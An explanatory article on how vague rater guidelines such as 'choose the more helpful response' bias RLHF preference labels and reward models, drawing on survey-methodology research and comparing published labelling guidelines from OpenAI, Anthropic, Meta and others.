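# Ambiguous rater guidelines as a source of noise and bias in preference data

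## How preference labels are made and used

To create preference data, a person reads a prompt (something a user typed to a language model) and two responses, then records which response is better. Companies that build language models collect tens of thousands of these choices and use them to train their models to give the kind of answer people choose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

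The person who judges is the rater, and the recorded judgement is a preference label. Raters work from a guideline, which consists of the question on the screen and any definitions, examples and rules that come with it. Guidelines rely on everyday words such as "helpful", which conscientious raters can interpret differently. When they do, their labels mix judgements of different things, and a model trained on them can learn something nobody meant to teach it.

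### From a prompt to a label

Suppose a user asks, "How long does it take to get a passport?" A developer has three candidate responses:

- Response A: "Six weeks."
- Response B: "Usually four to six weeks, longer in summer; check the current estimate."
- Response C: "Which country, and is it a renewal?"

The guideline is a single line: "Choose the more helpful response." A rater sees the question and two of the responses, say A and B, and clicks on one. The developer stores the click with the question and both responses, and that record is one preference label. Response B is an example of hedging, which means stating uncertainty, conditions or limits in an answer. Response C is a clarifying question, which asks the user for missing information before or instead of answering.

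Developers ask for comparisons because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. He also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Most projects record more than which response a rater chose. Raters may mark their preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale without ties, as in Anthropic's early work. Developers commonly discard this detail before training and keep only which response won. Guidelines are usually longer than one line. A developer who buys labels from a data company first agrees on the instructions with it, and Lambert describes such instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and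 priorities. Under a typical contract, the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the early batches for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones.

Few developers publish the details of how they collect preference labels. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes from start to finish how its researchers built a set of 40,476 comparisons. They took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and generated each pair of responses with two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for "neither response is valid". Each rater also wrote a sentence or two of justification. The raters,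 more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, could search the web but could not use a language model.

Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data. They dropped any pair that at least one rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three scores were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the scores and rounded the result.

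Suppose these rules are applied to the passport question, with A as the first response and B as the second. If three of five raters give +2 and two give −2, the two −2 scores are removed as outliers and the pair enters the data as a unanimous +2. If there are only three raters, and they give +2, +2 and −2, the pair is dropped. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to zero, and the researchers did not train reward models on zeros. The disagreement does not reach the training data in any of these cases.

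Wang and colleagues took large disagreements between raters as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. A guideline that raters understood in two ways would produce the same disagreement. They also found that one data company's raters mostly gave strong ratings, while raters at another company, which handled the languages other than English, mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale. They suggest that the first company may have trained its raters, openly or not, to judge more strongly, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. If training is the cause, the written guidelines are only part of what guides raters.

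### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference labels to score responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks B. The function σ (sigma) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half.

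The difference between the scores is the log-odds of the choice. Suppose 75 out of 100 raters pick B. The odds for B are then 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. So B's score should be about 1.1 higher than A's, and applying sigma to that difference gives 0.75 again.

The model starts with meaningless scores, and training fits them to the labels. For each label, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With a gap of 1.1 in favour of B, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picks B and 1.39 if the rater picks A. The program adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the whole data set. When three quarters of the labels favour B, the average is lowest at a gap of 1.1, because a wider gap would raise the total penalty on the A labels by more than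 it lowered the total on the B labels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score would not change any predicted choice. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. The model also has to score texts that no rater saw, and it can do this only by using features that the winning responses had in common, such as their length, their tone, or whether they hedged.

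The formula also rests on strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A), a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and the labels are independent, with no effects of individual raters. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The last one matters most for the study of guidelines. The score r depends on the prompt and the response, and the formula has no term for who judged or for what that person took "helpful" to mean. A 75–25 split among 100 raters gives a fitted gap of 1.1 whether they all understood the guideline alike and found the choice fairly close, or 75 understood it one way and 25 another and none of them hesitated.

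Developers use the reward model to train a language model towards high-scoring responses, or to select the best of several drafts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then rates the helpfulness of each and ranks them. It too learned from the HelpSteer3 labels, so its ratings still depend on how raters understood their guidelines.

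### Where human labels still enter in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of training signal. A program can check a mathematics problem against a known answer or run tests on code, so nobody needs to state a preference. Developers also use AI raters, which are language models that produce preference labels or scores from a written guideline. Lambert notes that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

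Developers still use human labels. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage that combines checkable rewards with RLHF and sends each sample either to an automatic checker or to a reward model. For conversation, NVIDIA trained a specialist "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. It then trained the final Super model to imitate that teacher on 20% of the prompts in one round and 30% in the next.

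According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preference labels and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response) are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. The two overlap in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which used human preference labels to train a system that writes rubrics. The raters' understanding of "better" therefore enters one step earlier, where it is harder to see.

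People's votes also determine one of the best-known rankings of finished models. On the public site Arena, visitors type a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and its *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry model. The newest flagship models are still ranked this way. In late November, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and noted that the scores reflect users' subjective preference and do not measure absolute ability.

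Developers also use votes of this kind in training. NVIDIA trained the reward model behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on a mix of HelpSteer3 labels, Arena votes and some synthetic safety data. It treated the labels and votes as the same kind of evidence, although Arena voters judge answers to their own questions and HelpSteer3 raters followed a detailed guideline to judge answers to other people's questions.

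### Three careful raters and the passport question

Someone who typed the passport question on Arena would know which country they meant and whether they were renewing. A paid rater knows neither and has only the instruction "Choose the more helpful response" to go by.

One rater takes this to mean the response that answers the user's question, and picks A because it gives the length of time the user wanted at a glance. Another takes it to mean the response that would leave the user knowing the most, and picks B, since waiting times change with the season and a traveller who counts on exactly six weeks in June may miss a flight. A third takes it to mean the response most likely to lead this particular user to the right figure, and picks C. The figure depends on the country and the type of application, so any number given now is a guess, and only C tries to avoid guessing. If the raters see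 the responses in pairs, they give the following labels.

| What the rater takes "more helpful" to ask | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response answers the question as asked? | A | B | A |
| Which response leaves the user knowing the most? | B | B | A |
| Which response will get this user to the right figure? | B | C | C |

All three raters did the task well as they understood it. None of them overlooked a fact, skipped an instruction or rushed, so more time or a reminder to concentrate would change nothing. Yet the clarifying question loses both of its comparisons by two votes to one.

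Survey researchers and psychologists use the term "construct" for the quality that the guideline's authors want judged, such as helpfulness as they understand it, and "reading" for what a particular rater thinks the guideline, or a word in it, means. The table shows three readings but not the construct, which can't be determined from the one-line guideline. If the authors wanted answers that a user can safely act on, the labels in favour of A are wrong for their purpose, though the rater who gave them did nothing wrong.

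Sometimes it is not settled whose idea of quality should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that in some projects raters seem to extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Raters have other roles in the literature too, but researchers mostly don't defend these roles or even distinguish between them. Raters who are told to choose what fits their own needs are the authority on quality. But a company that wants them to apply its own idea of helpfulness to a stranger's question has to tell them what that idea is.

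Errors in labels can be noise or bias. Noise is error with no consistent direction, such as a slip of the mouse that is as likely to favour A as B, and it averages out as labels are added. Bias is error that favours one kind of response, and it remains however many labels the developer buys. Suppose most of a company's raters share the first reading in the table, but the guideline's writers meant the last. Short, confident answers will keep beating clarifying questions, even after ten thousand more labels from the same raters under the same guideline.

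Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the reliability of their data, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They credit this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the removal of outlying scores and contested pairs. Labels can be this reliable and still have poor validity, because raters who all took "helpful" to mean "brief" would agree almost perfectly.

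Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that validity therefore has to come before any question of how to combine labels. People interpret identical questions differently and sometimes answer without holding an opinion. In two RLHF data sets, they found that inconsistency skewed the labels in a particular direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, though it concerns harm rather than helpfulness. A filter for inconsistency would also miss the three passport raters, because each would choose the same response if asked again a month later.

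## What survey research found about ambiguous questions

Survey researchers faced the problem of the three passport raters long before anyone trained a language model. A statistics office measuring employment asks thousands of people the same question and relies on them all to interpret it the same way. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly with questions about furniture, bedrooms and cigarettes. These questions seem much clearer than "Which response is more helpful?", but people still interpret them differently often enough to change the results.

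### Four steps from question to answer

Survey methodologists commonly break the act of answering into four steps. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper on what the makers of training data could learn from surveys, set them out. For a rater at work on the passport question, the steps look like this:

1. Comprehension: the person works out what the question and the answer options mean. The rater decides what "more helpful" asks for.
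2. Retrieval: the person searches memory for relevant information. The rater recalls that waiting times vary by country and season.
3. Judgement: the person combines that information into an answer. The rater concludes that Response B would serve the user a little better than A.
4. Mapping: the person fits the answer to the options on offer. The rater turns "a little better" into +1.

People can also go back a step. The answer options, for instance, may change how someone understands the question.

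Respondents can fail at any of these steps. They may forget things, not bother to think them through, or find no option that fits. They can also misunderstand the question. If they don't know a word, they may hesitate or ask about it. But if they know the word and give it a different meaning from the one the question writer intended, the misunderstanding is very hard to notice. They recall the right facts for the wrong question, weigh them carefully and answer confidently, so nobody can tell from the answer that they misunderstood.

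Survey respondents also satisfice, which means they settle for an answer that is good enough instead of working through all four steps. They may pick the first acceptable option or stop reading halfway down a list. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which respondents tended not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believed they already understood the concept. Raters may skip a guideline's definition of "helpful" for the same reason, since few people think they need one.

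A test item with a known answer can catch a rater who is satisficing. But careful raters who interpret a word differently, like the three in the passport example, will pass it unless the answer depends on that word.

### What people infer from the rest of the form

People answering a standard questionnaire can't ask what an unclear question means, as they could in conversation, so they look for clues elsewhere on the form. Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people assume that a speaker is being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Respondents assume the same of a questionnaire, so they treat its layout and numbers as meaningful, even where the designers chose them for convenience.

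In one experiment, researchers asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some people saw the points numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to +5. On the first scale, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5, but on the second only 13% chose one of the equivalent points, from −5 to 0. Follow-up experiments showed that this was because people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of outstanding achievements when it was numbered 0, but outright failure when it was numbered −5.

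Answer options can also change what people think a question is about. Researchers asked people how often they felt "really irritated". People assumed the question was about major annoyances when the options ran from "less than once a year" to "more than once a month", and about minor ones when the options offered higher frequencies.

People also use neighbouring questions to interpret an ambiguous one. In one study, German students gave their opinion of an "educational contribution" that the researchers had made up. Those who had just estimated American tuition fees took it to be money that students would pay, while those who had just estimated Swedish student grants took it to be money that students would receive, and liked it better.

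Respondents do not use every clue to a question's meaning. People asked how often they were angry "last year" think of more serious episodes than people asked about "last week". This difference shrank or disappeared when researchers used the same period for several unrelated questions. Respondents apparently concluded that the period was a standard feature of the form.

The scale and the neighbouring items on a rating screen therefore work as part of the guideline. Suppose a rater scores the clarifying question about the passport on its own, using a scale whose lowest point is labelled "not at all helpful". If the scale runs from 0 to 4, the rater might give a 0 because the response contains no information yet. If it runs from −2 to +2, the lowest point seems to mean that the response does harm, so the rater would probably choose a higher one. This is an extrapolation from the success-in-life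 experiment, but a developer could easily test it before collecting preference data.

### Does a floor lamp count as furniture?

Under strict standardisation, the traditional survey practice, interviewers read each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says something like "Whatever it means to you." This is meant to stop interviewers from influencing answers. The psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad suspected that it also let respondents interpret the same question in different ways, and they ran a series of experiments to test this.

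In the main laboratory experiment in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004), 55 professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents. Each respondent answered 12 questions from real government surveys, such as "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" The questions were about fictional people, and respondents answered them using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions that the interviewers never saw. Every question had a correct answer because the agencies had written official definitions of their terms.

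Half of the cases were straightforward, such as a receipt for an end table, and half were complicated, such as a receipt for a floor lamp. The official definition of furniture covers tables, sofas, bookcases and much else, but excludes lamps, so the correct answer for the lamp is no. The agencies had already pretested all 12 questions, some of them extensively.

The researchers trained five groups of interviewers to handle questions about meaning in different ways. In straightforward cases, respondents almost always answered correctly whatever the interviewer did. The table combines the results for all the complicated cases, including the lamp. The accuracy figures are from a later review, Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (2005).

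| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers in complicated cases | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeat the question (strict standardisation) | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked, or whenever it seemed necessary | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Explain in their own words if asked, or whenever it seemed necessary | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

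Improving from 28% to 87% took interviews more than three times as long. Across the five groups, the gain was about seven percentage points per extra minute. Some of that time was wasted, because interviewers who could volunteer explanations also gave them in straightforward cases. One weakness of the design is that the first and last rows come from 1996 and the other three from 1998, though the researchers used the same questions and scenarios and recruited similar people both times.

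Respondents often failed to notice that they needed help. In the four groups where they could get an explanation, they asked for one in only 47% of the complicated cases, so much of the gain in the last row came from interviewers who gave explanations without being asked. An explanation also had to be relevant to help. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers gave only parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the scenario, and respondents got 33% right, hardly more than with no explanation.

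Raters read questions on a screen, with no interviewer to explain them. Conrad and Schober also tested that situation, using the same questions and scenarios on a computer with definitions one click away. Respondents looked up definitions in 83% of the complicated cases when they were instructed to do so to be sure of understanding the questions correctly, but in only 23% when they were merely told that definitions were available. Clicking took the same effort in both groups. The groups differed in whether people had a reason to think that an ordinary word might have a special meaning.

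In another experiment, people had to decide whether a den used for sleeping counted as a bedroom, either to answer a survey question or to look up a home's rent in a table listing rents by number of bedrooms. Those looking up the rent opened the definition about twice as often (48% against 23%), presumably because they would get the wrong rent if they misunderstood. Conrad and Schober point out that a misunderstanding in a survey is the researcher's problem. In preference labelling, it is usually the developer's problem, unless someone checks the rater's work and pay depends on it.

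The researchers also found that adding an irrelevant part of a definition to a question could prompt people to check the rest. When asked how many people live in a house, respondents opened the full official definition 25% of the time with the original wording. This rose to 43% when the question included a note from the definition that live-in servants count, which had no bearing on the case. Including a part of the definition that did settle the case had no such effect (21%), perhaps because respondents felt they already had what they needed.

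### How often it happens outside the laboratory

The laboratory experiments deliberately made half of all cases complicated. Conrad and Schober (2000) wanted to learn how common such cases are in ordinary life. For *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, they interviewed 227 people from a national US sample twice, about a week apart. Both interviews used the same ten questions about the respondents' homes and purchases. The first interview was strictly standardised for everyone. For the second, 118 people had another strictly standardised interview and 109 had a conversational one, in which the interviewer could explain the questions freely.

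After a second strict interview, 11% of answers had changed, which is about what survey researchers expect from slips of memory and reporting. After a conversational interview, 22% had changed. Respondents who reported a purchase also listed what they had bought, which the researchers compared with the official definitions. Of the listed purchases, 57% met the definitions in strict interviews and 95% did in conversational ones. The median length was nine minutes for conversational interviews and five for strict ones.

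The experiment has two limits. Conrad and Schober had no independent record of what people had bought, so they inferred accuracy from the changed answers and the lists together. The conversational interviewers also warned people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, so the design cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the explanations. Even with the warning, respondents asked for help on only 4% of questions in a transcribed sample of the interviews.

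Misreadings like these don't necessarily cancel out, even when some people count too much and others too little. The usual reference for this point is Floyd Fowler's *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data* (1992). Fowler rewrote questions to define terms that had caused trouble in test interviews, and the survey's estimates shifted.

The changed answers in the telephone survey show the same thing. Between two strict interviews, 22 answers about purchases changed to yes and 25 changed to no, a nearly even split. When the second interview was conversational, 31 changed to yes and 59 to no. Ordinary slips were mostly noise, but the misreadings biased answers toward yes. People had been counting things the questions were not meant to cover, so the unexplained questions overstated how many households had made these purchases.

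The most useful result for anyone writing a definition is that people misread some terms in a few common ways and others in many. The researchers counted 139 misreadings of the question about "expenses for moving", and in 130 of them people included either their own petrol, food and lodging or the costs of moving without professionals, such as hiring a truck. A few extra words would have prevented nearly all of these misreadings. For "household furniture", people went wrong on 23 of the definition's 26 parts, too many for a short addition to cover. The word "helpful" could resemble either case, and the people writing a guideline can't tell which until they know how their raters read it.

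### Misreadings that leave the answer unchanged

Many misreadings do no harm. The clearest evidence comes from *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (2018), the final report on 131 interviews about smoking. Researchers asked people survey questions, then asked what they had taken the words to mean, and then repeated the questions with standard definitions. When people saw the definition, 12% changed their answer to whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, which determines whether the survey treats them as smokers. Some had counted cigars, pipes or marijuana. Others had left out cigarettes they had not bought or had only taken a puff from.

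The 2005 review reports an earlier analysis of 125 respondents, whose understanding differed from the official definition on at least one point 59% of the time. Their answers were unreliable in only 45% of those cases, since a misunderstanding doesn't always change the answer. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that pipe tobacco counts, but has never smoked a pipe, still answers correctly.

Explanations were also less dependable here than in the laboratory. Interviewers missed some misunderstandings, failed to clear up others, and sometimes seemed to make matters worse.

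Preference labels probably behave similarly. If one response is accurate and the other is rude or off topic, raters will choose the first whatever they take "helpful" to mean. The three readings of the passport question produced different labels because each response lacked something that another offered. A data set of mostly lopsided pairs could therefore show high agreement even under a very ambiguous guideline. The ambiguity would distort the labels on close pairs, including many where one response hedges or asks a question and the other just answers.

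### From facts to opinions

Most of the experiments on clarification asked factual questions whose terms had official definitions. Preference labels are opinions, and terms such as "helpful" have no official definition. In their telephone study, Conrad and Schober warned against extending the results to opinion questions. People may form opinions by a different mental process, and an interviewer who explains a term might influence the opinion.

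In 2005, Conrad and Schober reported that people's interpretations varied at least as much for terms in attitude questions as for terms in factual ones. Opinion surveys may therefore partly measure how people understood the words. Conrad and Schober could not say whether anyone could clarify the terms without pushing people towards an answer.

That worry applies to Arena's voters, who are supposed to judge by their own needs, so a detailed explanation of "better" would contaminate their votes. It doesn't apply to a company that pays raters to use the company's standard, because the company intends to influence them.

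The jump from 28% to 87% is a poor forecast even for that company. Schober and his colleagues could score accuracy only because every scenario had a right answer. A definition of furniture can also list what counts, which settles whether a lamp is included, but a definition of helpfulness usually relies on words such as "relevant" or "complete", which raters can also read differently.

Eckman and colleagues compare surveys and labelling more generally. A labelling task looks much like a web survey, with a question and a fixed set of answers, and both depend on people who understand the question and answer honestly. But surveys mostly ask people about themselves and end after putting many different questions to each person. Labelling tasks ask about something outside the rater and repeat the same question for item after item, often until the rater decides to quit. Survey researchers also want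 to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while developers want to predict the labels of items that nobody has judged.

A rater who misunderstands "helpful" repeats the mistake in every pair they judge, so the error affects more data than when a survey respondent misunderstands "furniture" in a single question.

### Experiments on labelling itself

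The best direct evidence that such effects occur in labelling comes from Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 raters in the United States to judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each rater to one of five screen layouts. All raters read a tutorial with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Three raters judged each tweet under each layout.

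| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

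The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The researchers suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Satisficing would explain the low counts. Survey respondents who can tick all the options that apply tend to tick one or two and move on, but they consider each option more carefully when they have to answer yes or no to each.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They tested the classifiers on tweets held back from training, using labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

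Those are small differences, but the classifiers also disagreed about which tweets were offensive. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The four classifiers trained on the other layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the classifier trained on single-screen labels at only 0.68 to 0.75. The layout had therefore affected what the model learned. There was no such split for hate speech.

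This experiment varied the layout and order of the questions and kept the definitions the same. It supports the general claim that the design of a labelling task shapes the resulting model, but it does not test the effect of ambiguous wording. The tweets also had no correct labels, so nobody can tell which layout best captured the concept being measured.

In 2024, Eckman and colleagues suspected that survey researchers' rules for wording questions would also improve labels: use plain, unambiguous terms, and put any definition in the question itself. They knew of no research on this. They also suggested testing instructions in cognitive interviews, as many surveys do with their questions.

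*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told raters to consider the dialect and the racial or ethnic background of a statement's author. Those raters labelled fewer statements as toxic. This shows that an instruction can shift labels in one direction, although this one gave raters a new consideration rather than clarifying an existing one.

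Later studies have come closer to isolating the effect of an unclear term, but they have not settled the question. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared three sets of instructions for labelling images: a short text, a longer text with good and bad examples, and the longer text with pictures. Each set contained more information than the last, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an unclear term from the effect of added information.

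*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) isolated the effect of wording, but with an AI rater. The researchers reworded one instruction in several ways meant to keep its meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. These figures do not show how people would react, but they suggest that a developer who gives the same guideline to an AI rater cannot assume that minor edits will leave the labels unchanged.

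Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that relatively little work examines how and why labelling errors arise. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, from a May 2026 course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) advised people who design labelling tasks to avoid ambiguous terms, show definitions on the screen and pretest the instructions. They presented this advice as principles tested in survey research. The labelling experiments in their slides deal with layout, the order of items and machine-suggested labels.

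Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the preference question itself in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people pairs of short paths that a delivery vehicle had taken across a grid in a simple computer game. In a simple version of the game, the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

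"Which path do you prefer?" has at least two sensible readings here. It can mean which path collected more points, or which path shows better decisions given the points still available. If a vehicle picks up a nearby coin while heading away from its destination, its path can be the better one under the first reading and the worse one under the second.

When the researchers changed only the question to encourage one reading, people's choices moved towards that reading, but the shift was statistically significant only for some readings and some versions of the game. Training worked better. The researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with feedback, and then collected 50 choices from each person. With only ten people in each group, training in either reading clearly shifted choices compared with those of untrained people.

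The training did not always carry over to new material. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged paths in another, those who had learned to count points still applied their rule. Those who had learned the harder rule about good decisions chose no differently from untrained people, and reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game tired them out. A rater who studies a long guideline and then judges conversations on unfamiliar subjects faces a similar load, and has no points table to check choices against.

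## What real guidelines leave open

A developer can find many of the ambiguities in a guideline before any rater sees it by testing it on a few real pairs of responses. For each pair, the developer argues from the guideline's text alone that the first response should win, then argues the same for the second. If both arguments hold up, the guideline does not determine which response is better, and the developer should write down the question that would settle it, such as "May a response ask for information before it answers?" The list of questions shows where raters could disagree, but not how many of them will.

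It helps to look for six kinds of gap:

1. a word without a definition, such as "helpful"
2. several criteria without an order of priority
3. no statement of whose judgement raters should give
4. no account of the user's situation
5. ties or scale points without a clear meaning
6. silence on hedged answers, clarifying questions and refusals

The best-known published rater guidelines were written for models that are now obsolete. OpenAI and Anthropic released theirs in 2022, and Meta described its own in 2023. The 2026 examples below come from research papers, and the companies behind today's leading models may use quite different guidelines.

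### Words without definitions

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a labelling company, defines helpfulness in one line, as output that "follows your instructions and helps solve your task". The definition is partly circular because it relies on the word "helps", so raters who value quick answers and raters who value thorough ones can both accept it and still choose differently.

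Mercor's definition of accuracy is more specific but may surprise people, because it also requires a response to include all relevant information. A rater who applied it would mark down "Six weeks" for leaving out the summer delays, while one who relied on the everyday meaning would check only whether six weeks was correct.

Survey designers have a rule against abstract terms. *Question Wording* (Lenzner and Menold, 2016) gives the example of asking people how often they attend "cultural events", a term no more abstract than "helpful". Some people think only of theatre and classical concerts, while others include pop concerts and poetry slams.

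OpenAI gave its raters much more detailed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reprints part of them. They illustrate helpfulness with a list of behaviours, including writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not assuming context that the user didn't give. For the passport question, the rule about context counts against both "Six weeks" and the hedged answer, since both assume a country, while the rule about answering the user's question counts against the clarifying question. The listed behaviours are clearer than the word "helpful", but raters still have to decide which of them matters most.

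### Criteria without an order

For its early chat assistant, Anthropic asked raters to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic also told raters that "lying isn't helpful", which makes honesty a part of helpfulness. That settles the case of outright lies, but not the choice between a very useful answer with one small error and a dull answer with none. The question asks about two things at once, which Lenzner and Menold call double-barrelled, and nobody can tell from the answer which of them the rater was judging.

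A developer can avoid the conflict by separating the criteria. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting helpfulness and safety labels under different guidelines and training a reward model on each set. Instructions for bomb-making could then count as helpful in one task and unsafe in the other. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of automatic judges for AI agents, gave raters one criterion for each pair of conversations and told them to ignore everything else, even if the conversation that did better on that criterion failed the user's task.

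Developers who want a single overall judgement need an order of priority, and their choices have been very different. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes an AI rater prompt that nearly reverses Mercor's order.

| Guideline | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT training labels (2022) | Helpfulness first |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT final evaluations (2022) | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception |
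| Anthropic (2022) | Helpfulness and honesty together; harmfulness in a separate task |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Helpfulness and safety in separate tasks |
| Mercor (undated) | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) | Overall judgement, with a fixed order for breaking ties |
| *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026, for an AI rater) | Harmlessness, then helpfulness only if the responses are equally harmless |
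| *PADMÉ* (2026) | One criterion per pair |

InstructGPT appears twice because OpenAI changed the order of priorities partway through. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They explain that putting safety first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they did not yet know which requests it should refuse in which applications, or how to keep it from refusing innocent ones. The paper reprints the evaluation instructions, so anyone who takes them for the training guidelines gets the priorities backwards.

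The evaluation instructions also contain an exception. Raters should prefer the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medical or legal advice. This is more sensible than a strict ranking, under which the smallest difference in harmlessness would outweigh any difference in helpfulness. But the exception relies on "much" and "slightly", which raters will interpret differently. They might also disagree about whether a passport question is high-stakes.

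The 2026 guideline for research reports has a similar difficulty. It gives no weights to its four criteria, so that the ratings can show how people trade them off. But when the criteria conflict, raters are supposed to follow a fixed order: whether the report meets the information need, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. The criteria conflict in most close pairs, so a rater can't be sure when to weigh them and when to apply the order.

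A ranking also can't help when no criterion favours either response. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes research by Buyl and colleagues that sorted preference data by whether a set of principles agreed, conflicted or favoured neither response in each pair. Conflict and indifference made up a large part of the data. A ranking settles the conflicts, but when the principles favour neither response, raters must choose by some standard of their own.

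### Whose judgement raters should give

According to the opening of Mercor's sample, the customer wants to know which responses "people prefer". A few lines later, the goal is to meet users' expectations, and the definition of helpfulness refers to "your task". A rater could reasonably report their own preference, predict a typical user's, or apply the customer's standard.

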